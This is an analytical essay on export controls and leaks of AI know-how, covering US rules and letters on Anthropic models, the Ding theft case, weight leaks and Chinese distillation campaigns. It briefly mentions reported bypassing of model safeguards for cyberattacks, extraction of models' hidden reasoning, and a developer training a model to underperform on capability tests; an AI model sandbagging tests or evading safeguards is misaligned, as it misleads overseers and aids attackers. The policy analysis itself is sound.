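The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. BIS also warned that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons or military-intelligence work, and that foreign companies that did this might be added to the Entity List.

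Entry 4E091 remained in the regulations for 18 months after this announcement, although some accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it stated that it had never enforced the 2025 rule.

The number of known violations of entry 4E091 is therefore no evidence of whether developers kept their model weights in the country. Officials had orders not to look for violations, and a lawyer could reasonably have told a client that the requirement was dormant. This is an extreme case of low priority, one of the reasons given earlier for low counts. Because officials weren't looking, nobody knows whether BIS could have run the system of operation counts, benchmarks and technical opinions that the entry needed.

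### The Fable and Mythos letters

Commerce next tried to control AI models by sending an is-informed letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer. Commerce can use such a letter to tell a single company, privately and without publishing a rule, that it needs a licence for a stated item. The letter to Anthropic covered two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

- **2 June 2026.** An executive order created a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releasing advanced models.
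- **12 June.** Commerce sent the letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could have either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all users.
- **16 June.** Bloomberg published the letter.
- **23 June.** Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government.
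- **26 June.** In a second letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was not part of this exemption.
- **1 July.** Fable returned.

According to public reporting that Mayer Brown cites, the letter followed a warning from another American company. The company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full abilities for cyberattacks, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The government was concerned about what users could do with the models rather than about a known leak of weights or methods.

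The letter concerned foreign persons, but Anthropic temporarily cut off everyone, including Americans, saying it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. The legal test is hard to apply online, which helps explain why. An employer can ask to see an employee's passport or residence card, but an online service has only an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, none of which settles whether a user is a foreign person. Location doesn't settle it because a French citizen on a work visa in Ohio is a foreign person, while an American on holiday in Paris is not.

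The 2025 rule had expressly exempted the two groups that the letter affected most: customers using a model over the internet and foreign employees of American developers. BIS had argued then that people abroad could safely benefit from advanced models as long as the weights stayed in secure locations. In June 2026 the government was worried about the models' answers, which securing the weights would not have addressed.

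#### The legal grounds and the objections

Commerce relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

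The second provision fits the letter badly because the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government's fear some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The letter also did not identify any controlled item whose production or use "required" the models, which is the usual test under the regulations for what counts as technology.

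The more important question is whether letting somebody use a model is an export at all. BIS had said in its three advisory opinions on cloud software that remote use was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter also stretches the rule on deemed exports too far. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and a person who types a question into Fable sees neither the weights nor the architecture. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The essay compares using a model to receiving a program's compiled object code. An expert can sometimes work out the source code from the object code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

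That comparison works only for people inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Anthropic sends users abroad the model's answers, but not the model itself.

The government could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a competing model, so access gives away part of what the model can do. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also raised the possibility that an individual answer might be controlled technology. If a model explained to a foreign user how to make a controlled turbine blade, the company might well have exported that explanation. But this argument would support controls on particular answers, while the letter required a licence for two whole models, whatever users asked them.

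Some of the objections to the letter are weaker. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the published-information exclusion because so many people used the software. Customers could use Fable, but they could not copy its weights or pass them on, so it is hard to see how Anthropic had published them. The letter also had a stronger legal basis where it covered some of Anthropic's staff, because opening a file of weights probably reveals technology. If the courts had to rule on each part of the letter separately, they would have been more likely to uphold the part about foreign engineers who handled weights than the part about customers.

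Legion asked the court to set the letter aside, arguing that it exceeded the powers Congress gave Commerce. The company also argued that a model's outputs are informational materials, which Congress has protected from economic sanctions. Sanctions cover services more easily than export controls do, so this argument would matter most if the government moved such a restriction to sanctions law.

#### What kind of control the letters tried

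The first letter stopped access immediately, because a single provider could switch the models off and anyone with an account could check that it had. Officials didn't need informants, customs searches or an audit of old emails. All three of the jet engine company's transfers, including the shipped machine, would have been harder to stop.

The episode therefore provides little evidence about controlling know-how that has already left a company. If a foreign employee had read Anthropic's training code before 12 June, she still knew what was in it afterwards, and switching off the official service would not have affected any copy of the weights that somebody had already made. The letters tested whether a government could make a known company stop offering a service, but not whether officials would notice an engineer explaining a training method to a friend abroad. The enforcement record is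 about this second, harder problem.

The letters may still affect how companies behave. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS keeps to the reasoning of the first letter, any firm that sells AI tools over the internet could need licences for foreign customers, and so could firms whose foreign staff maintain the systems. On a narrower reading, the government wanted to deal only with dangerous cyber abilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing technical limits in its holding category for items not yet on the regular list. Every developer could then read the same rule, whereas only the recipient of a private letter knows for certain what it contains.

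### From weights to the remote use of chips

The November 2026 rule moved the control back to hardware. An exporter of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, and to data centres that change their customers after the chips arrive (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

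BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing power. The strictest chip controls in the 2025 rule began at 4,800 units, so the limit equals 2,500 chips at that level, or far fewer of the most powerful ones. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the 2025 rule's allowance for small orders would have let companies export more than twice the limit without a licence. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres that work as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by dividing a large training job among several buildings. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

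Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS removed both entry 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. BIS did not replace either with another control on weights. It kept some of the 2025 rule's provisions on chips, including those that apply American law worldwide to advanced chips made with American technology.

| What the measure dealt with | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letters | November 2026 rule |
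| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed weights | Licence from 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Licence for two named models | Removed the 2025 entry |
| Using a model over the internet | No new limit | Licence for foreign persons | Can bring a data centre's chips under the rule |
| Foreign staff of American developers | Exempt | Covered, then exempt for Mythos 5 | No new limit |
| Remote use of chips | Conditions for some buyers | Not covered | Licence above a set amount |
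| Training methods | Not listed | Not named | Not listed |

Chips are easier to trace than know-how, and a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide. But the rule depends on knowing who is using the chips, and customs forms do not record that. WilmerHale reads the rule as covering even a data centre whose permitted customer trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, so the exporter may have to ask about its customer's customers. BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. Companies therefore have to do much of the investigating, as they did when BIS relied on chip designers to monitor their own foreign staff.

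Chip controls also protect training methods more than finished weights, because a company that learns an American training method still needs a great deal of computing power to use it, while a thief who has the weights needs far less to run the model. After November 2026, nothing in the control list deals specifically with stolen weights.

#### Whether BIS had the authority

The rule raised the same legal question as the Fable letter. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency regulate remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale reported on 18 November 2026 that the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

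Mayer Brown and WilmerHale treat the bill as a sign that BIS may lack this power. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to settle doubts about powers an agency already has. The November rule is also easier to defend than the Fable letter. Shipping chips to Malaysia is an export in the ordinary sense, and BIS has long attached conditions to what buyers do with controlled goods. Its claim is weaker when chips have been in a data centre for a year and the operator takes on a Chinese customer. BIS calls that change of use a transfer within the country, although the chips have not moved.

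In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. An agency that doubts its own rule may not enforce it energetically, though the wording alone is weak evidence of that.

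The rule could soon increase the number of known violations. BIS said that an older section of the EAR already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies in breach should disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements significant but contestable. If many companies come forward in 2027, that year's figures will include violations that took place years earlier, under an interpretation that some of the companies did not know about, which will make them harder to compare with the figures for 2025.

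### China's controls on AI know-how

China restricts AI exports through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added several kinds of AI know-how to the part that requires a licence, including technology for recommending content to individual users. The US government was then pressing ByteDance, a Chinese company, to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which depends on this technology. The Chinese entry names a method, which entry 4E091 did not, but it is much narrower than a general control on training recipes.

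Chinese officials have applied these laws to a company that had left China. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. The announcement shows that the ministry thought those rules could apply to know-how that had left with its developers. An American regulator would focus mainly on what technology an engineer released and to which country.

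Reports that China limits the travel of its AI specialists are less certain. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely. Both relied on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, China was trying to contain tacit knowledge by keeping people at home, which is closer to what the weapons cases suggest a government would have to do. Such travel limits heavily restrict people who may have done nothing wrong, and they cannot stop those people from explaining a method over the telephone.

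## How AI weights and training recipes have reached others

A thief needs hours to copy the weights of a large model, whereas an engineer can remember the main points of its training recipe. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, copying them takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

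or about 2.2 hours. A written recipe of 5,000 words takes up about 30 kilobytes and crosses the same connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. Its author could read it aloud over the telephone in little more than half an hour.

Network monitoring can detect the weights leaving because the transfer is unusually large, and a company can slow it by limiting traffic out of the computers that hold them. At one megabit a second, copying the weights would take about 93 days, while the recipe would take a quarter of a second. To catch the recipe, monitoring software has to recognise one document among ordinary emails and uploads, and no software can detect a recipe that an employee has memorised.

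A complete recipe is larger than this, because it includes the training code and the data. In the earlier example of a model at the 2025 American threshold, the training data was 17 trillion words or parts of words, which would fill about 68 terabytes at four bytes each. But a rival that can collect its own data mainly needs to know which data to choose and how to filter it, and a few pages can explain that.

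### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI know-how. He took technical documents, not model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described the data centres in which Google trains and runs large models, including the design of its AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The documents were therefore more about how to run a large training job than about what to teach the model.

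Ding uploaded files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. During that time, a Beijing start-up, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that it would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. An indictment in 2024 accused him of taking more than 500 files, and another in 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*.

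According to The Wire China, Google's security staff explained at Ding's trial why they had missed his copying. Their software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, it recorded about two billion while Ding was copying, and his thousand or so files were roughly one in two million of them. The software also relied on identifying details that his copies no longer contained.

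Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed 66 files he had uploaded. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding's laptop connection showed that he was in China during the call, but Google didn't notice that its badge records placed him in California.

At the end of that month, somebody outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour later and soon called in the FBI, whose agents searched his house the day before he was due to fly back to China. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload. Ding was unusually easy to expose because he had advertised Google's technology on stage.

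In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. In that ruling the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. At the sentencing on 1 September he called it "systematic" and "brazen", and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison.

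Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Mint reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

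In October, the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related companies. Prosecutors had said that MiraclePlus bought a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan, but The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested.

The case proves that the files left Google's network, but there is little evidence that anyone in China learned from them. Prosecutors did not show that Ding had sent them to anybody. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that someone could use them to replicate any part of Google's system. Even before the case began, a recruiter had passed on a similar doubt from a Chinese company, which said that Google's staff might not adapt well elsewhere because Google built most of its infrastructure itself.

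Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after someone left the job. He was wrong about the law, because remembered information can also be a trade secret, but an employer can hardly check what a former employee remembers.

Google would have had no reason under export-control law to keep the files from Ding. He had become a US permanent resident in 2021, so showing them to him was not a deemed export. Prosecutors relied on trade-secret law, which protects a company's property regardless of the employee's nationality.

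### Lawsuits between AI companies

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds, and does not establish that Li passed anything on.

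xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI called the suit harassment. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, mainly because it described what former employees had done and too little that OpenAI had done, but allowed xAI to file a revised version. The ruling did not decide whether any employee had taken secrets.

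These suits are weak evidence of how often recipes leak. xAI may have had other reasons to sue, since it was competing with OpenAI for staff and customers and Musk was already suing OpenAI over its change of corporate structure. But other leaks may go unreported because companies prefer not to describe their secrets in court. The employees in these cases moved between American companies, so even a proven theft might not have involved an export.

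### Stolen weights

No rival or foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted the files on an internet forum. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of a model.

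In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and the leak became known because the files were on public websites. A state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them, so the two known leaks don't indicate how common secret copying is.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which listed 38 ways of attacking a company that holds weights. They proposed five levels of security, ranging from one that would keep out amateurs to one that would withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. They thought companies would need government help to reach the highest level. The report was an expert assessment of what attackers might do and did not count actual thefts.

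In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its strongest model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It did not claim that these measures would stop the most capable states. Limits on data transfer help protect a terabyte of weights, but do little to protect a training recipe of 30 kilobytes.

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

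### Distillation

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic later accused Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers, which Lawfare describes, and then seven Chinese laboratories in September. Most of the later figures in the table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

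| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
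| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | over 3.4 million |

The rows cannot be added together because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. They also don't show clearly how much the practice grew. DeepSeek's figure rose about eightyfold, but Anthropic had improved its detection, and the July figure came from a different activity. Anthropic says DeepSeek was diverting requests to Claude from people who thought they were using DeepSeek's own models. Moonshot allegedly did the same and showed its customers Claude's answers. Some of these exchanges may have served customers without becoming training data.

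Anthropic says it identified who was behind the campaigns from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its most specific claim is about MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic launched a new model of its own, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That pattern would be hard to explain as ordinary use, but outsiders have not seen the logs.

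OpenAI's evidence is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests over two days in July 2026 in which more than 4,000 users tried to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide. OpenAI said these attempts did not necessarily succeed. It linked a core group to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

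American agencies went further in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Five of the six were also on Anthropic's list of seven. The two lists are not independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

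The agencies' document also gives a timeline that conflicts with the models' release dates. It states that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the confusion, but nobody could have collected answers from GPT-5 by mid-2025.

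The Chinese government called the allegations unfounded and distillation a common practice, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also cites a report that an American developer, Thinking Machines, had used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. That supports the claim that distillation is common, but Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

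A developer has a fair chance of noticing distillation through its own service because the exchanges pass through its servers, unlike a conversation between engineers. In October IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The same article describes anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot had then turned to OpenAI's newest model. If the claims are true, Anthropic's defences moved part of the problem to OpenAI. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it still detects, and some developers reportedly buy records of other customers' conversations.

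#### What answers reveal about a recipe

Distillation conveys a model's abilities more than the recipe behind them. A developer who collects a strong model's answers sees how it solves problems, and sometimes its reasoning steps, but not its architecture, its mix of training data or the settings that kept training stable.

The amounts of data are consistent with this. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 words or parts of words, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 2 per cent of the 17 trillion in the earlier example. That is far too little for the main stage of training but plenty for the later stage, in which a developer teaches a model to reason or write code. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one such step when making R1, so even 150,000 well-chosen answers could matter.

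In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. When trained on R1's answers, the model solved about 73 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied a training method like R1's directly to the small model, it solved 47 per cent. The answers therefore helped the small model more than the recipe did, but the recipe is more useful to a developer who wants to build a stronger model whose answers can be used to train others.

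A developer can also use a strong model as an assistant in working out its own training recipe. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build Alibaba's internal training infrastructure and to do research on model architecture. The agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software. Claude can be useful for this work without having information about how Anthropic trained it.

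### Published methods and open weights

Chinese and American developers learn much of what they know about each other's methods from published papers. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason, and a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature*. Anyone, including the American companies that had kept their own methods secret, could read it.

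The central step is simple. The model writes a group of answers to a question that has a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then gives answer *i* a score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. It adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and limits how far each adjustment can go.

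Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes whatever reasoning led to the four correct answers more likely, without using a worked solution. In DeepSeek's first experiment with this method, a model's success rate in the mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

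DeepSeek did not publish its training data or training code. The training method needs a large supply of questions of suitable difficulty, because if all 16 answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a public project to rebuild the missing parts.

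R1's origins are disputed. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it worked, and later accused DeepSeek of collecting outputs from OpenAI's models. During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though its web data might have contained some. Both accounts could be partly right, because the published method works without a competitor's answers but could work better with them.

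Other developers were also close behind o1. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published a training method that also rewarded verifiably correct answers, and Moonshot published a similar one in the same week as DeepSeek. It is unlikely that all three stole the method. However, OpenAI had made public that training a model to reason at length worked, and researchers choose their experiments partly by what they know is possible.

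People carry methods between companies too. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can usually leave one developer and immediately start at another. She may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but she can use her general skill, including her sense of which experiments are likely to fail. Courts cannot separate trade secrets from general skill very precisely.

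### What a short lag shows

Several organisations have estimated how far Chinese or open models trail the best American ones. If an American model first reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese model matches it in August, the lag is seven months.

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.
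- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026.
- The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months.

The British figure measures something slightly different, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. All three figures depend on the choice of tests. A developer can prepare a model for well-known public tests, which makes it seem closer to the frontier than it is. The figures also cover only models that developers have released or submitted for testing, so they exclude any that a leading company uses only internally.

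Chinese developers could be only seven months behind American ones without having obtained their secrets. R1 appeared about four months after o1, and the published record offers several lawful explanations. Good researchers can discover a method independently, read a paper that contains most of it, or hire someone who has done similar work. A follower also avoids many failed experiments because the leader has shown which goals are achievable.

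A short lag is only weak evidence of theft, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer used stolen methods, and expects a short lag in 60 per cent of cases with theft and 50 per cent of cases without it. A short lag should then raise her estimate only to about 34 per cent. It would be stronger evidence if lawful routes were much slower than she assumed, but nobody has measured their speed separately.

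Anthropic interprets the lag differently. It argues that the Chinese laboratories' apparent progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, and that export controls on chips therefore work better than they seem to. This may be true of some models, and Anthropic has logs that outsiders lack, but it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the extracted answers and comparing the results.

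A long lag would not rule out theft either, because a company with a stolen recipe could still be short of chips. Better evidence of a leak would be an unpublished setting or an unusual mistake that appeared in two companies' code, but investigators would need access to both codebases to find it.

### Skill and computing power

Some of the skill in training a large model is tacit, though probably less than in designing a nuclear weapon, because engineers can run many small experiments and see the results within hours. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of engineers who had spent about two months training a model with 175 billion parameters. They restarted training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and repeatedly changed settings when it became unstable. Newcomers can learn from the logbook what went wrong, but they can't fully learn from it how to judge quickly what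 to try next.

According to DeepSeek's own report, its well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 covers only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. A stolen recipe would save a rival much of that earlier work, but the rival would still have to pay for the final run.

Suppose training a model with an ordinary recipe takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. The table shows how long training would take with that recipe and with a secret one that needs a third as many operations.

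| Chips | Ordinary recipe | Recipe three times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |

Even with the better recipe, a company with 1,000 chips would produce a model that was out of date before it was finished. A company with 100,000 chips could train such a model in a month without it. For a company between those two, the recipe cuts training time from most of a year to about three months. Several Chinese developers seem to be in roughly that position.

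By contrast, the one-terabyte model in the first example would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing users' requests would take a few more. A criminal group or a small laboratory could run the model on that many chips, while only a large company or a state could make full use of the recipe. But better models will overtake the stolen one, and the thief would have to steal again to keep up, whereas a developer who had learned the recipe could improve on it.

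## Proposals for controlling AI know-how, tested against the record

An inspector can search for a copied file of weights or a data centre full of chips, but a training recipe leaves much less evidence. Proposals for controlling AI know-how differ mainly in the evidence they rely on and the burden on laboratories of producing it.

### A narrow list entry for weights

BIS deleted its entry on model weights in November 2026, but a government could write a narrower one. Brockmann of SIPRI suggests entries for sensitive AI systems that include technical parameters to help exporters classify their data and models. He would also extend military end-use controls to certain high-risk destinations and customers, so that a government could stop a sale to a particular buyer even if the model were not on a control list.

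A new entry could define controlled models by what they can do on a stated test instead of by the number of training operations, which can't be determined from a file of weights. An inspector who had the file could run the test, although a developer might train a model to do badly on it.

This would impose little burden, but also change little, because few companies have such weights and most of them already guard them for commercial reasons. It would matter most to a developer that wanted to sell its weights or store them abroad, and it would not cover the training recipe.

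### Licences for laboratory staff

Commerce briefly required licences for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) name the deemed-export rule and the ITAR among existing American frameworks that could contain dangerous AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. A permanent licence requirement would put training methods on a control list and make a laboratory apply before showing them to a foreign employee.

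Officials would then learn in advance who would see which methods, information they don't get under the 2022 exemption for chip designers. They still wouldn't hear what colleagues said to each other, and BIS has a poor record of checking whether employers obey licence conditions. The rule also wouldn't have covered Linwei Ding, because he was a permanent resident.

Licence requirements could seriously hurt recruitment. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. It counted people with papers at a major conference, NeurIPS, and used the country of the first degree as a proxy for origin. The figures are four years old and don't show how many researchers would need a licence, since many have become citizens or permanent residents.

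In a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers, about 630 would have taken their first degree abroad, and perhaps a third of those, 210, would still need a licence. If each needed a separate licence and waited 62 days, BIS's average in 2025, their waits would total about 36 years.

A researcher who gave up and left would take her skill with her. The Carnegie Endowment later followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. This supports BIS's argument that foreign talent is worth the risk, because researchers who stay are not taking their knowledge to Chinese laboratories. Some of the 87 could still have passed on methods while working at American institutions.

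### Security standards and open logs

A government could also require laboratories to meet a minimum level of security, such as one of the five RAND's researchers defined, and to open their access logs to auditors. Brockmann argues that enforcement against intangible transfers has to rely on specialised audits using digital forensics, and that companies can comply only if they manage data and access properly. An auditor could see who had opened or copied which file, and could test whether a company's safeguards work. BIS has not tested chip designers' safeguards in this way.

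The Ding case suggests that auditors should use the logs to check a sample of employees rather than a sample of transfers. About one in two million of the transfers that Google's software recorded at the time was his, so an auditor who examined 10,000 transfers at random would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one of his. If 2,000 employees had access to the files, an auditor who chose 100 of them at random and traced everything they had copied would have had a 5 per cent chance of choosing Ding. Auditors who did this at many companies could also estimate roughly how common illicit copying is.

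Detailed records of what employees read intrude on their privacy, and strict limits on access slow researchers who need each other's code. Few auditors have the necessary skill. The proposal would also do little to protect the main ideas of a recipe, because employees can remember them.

### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

Employees may notice things that appear in no log, such as an engineer explaining a training method to a visitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, describes how a programme could encourage employees to report what they notice. Employees would confidentially see some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so that they could spot false statements. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the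 employer to suppress a report. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would add legal protection for whistleblowers. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that barred a protected report, forbid retaliation against the whistleblower's family and close associates, and oblige states to offer asylum. They point out that the nuclear inspection system has no comparable protection for informants. Frits Veerman, who says Dutch officials told him to keep quiet about A. Q. Khan, might have fared better under such rules.

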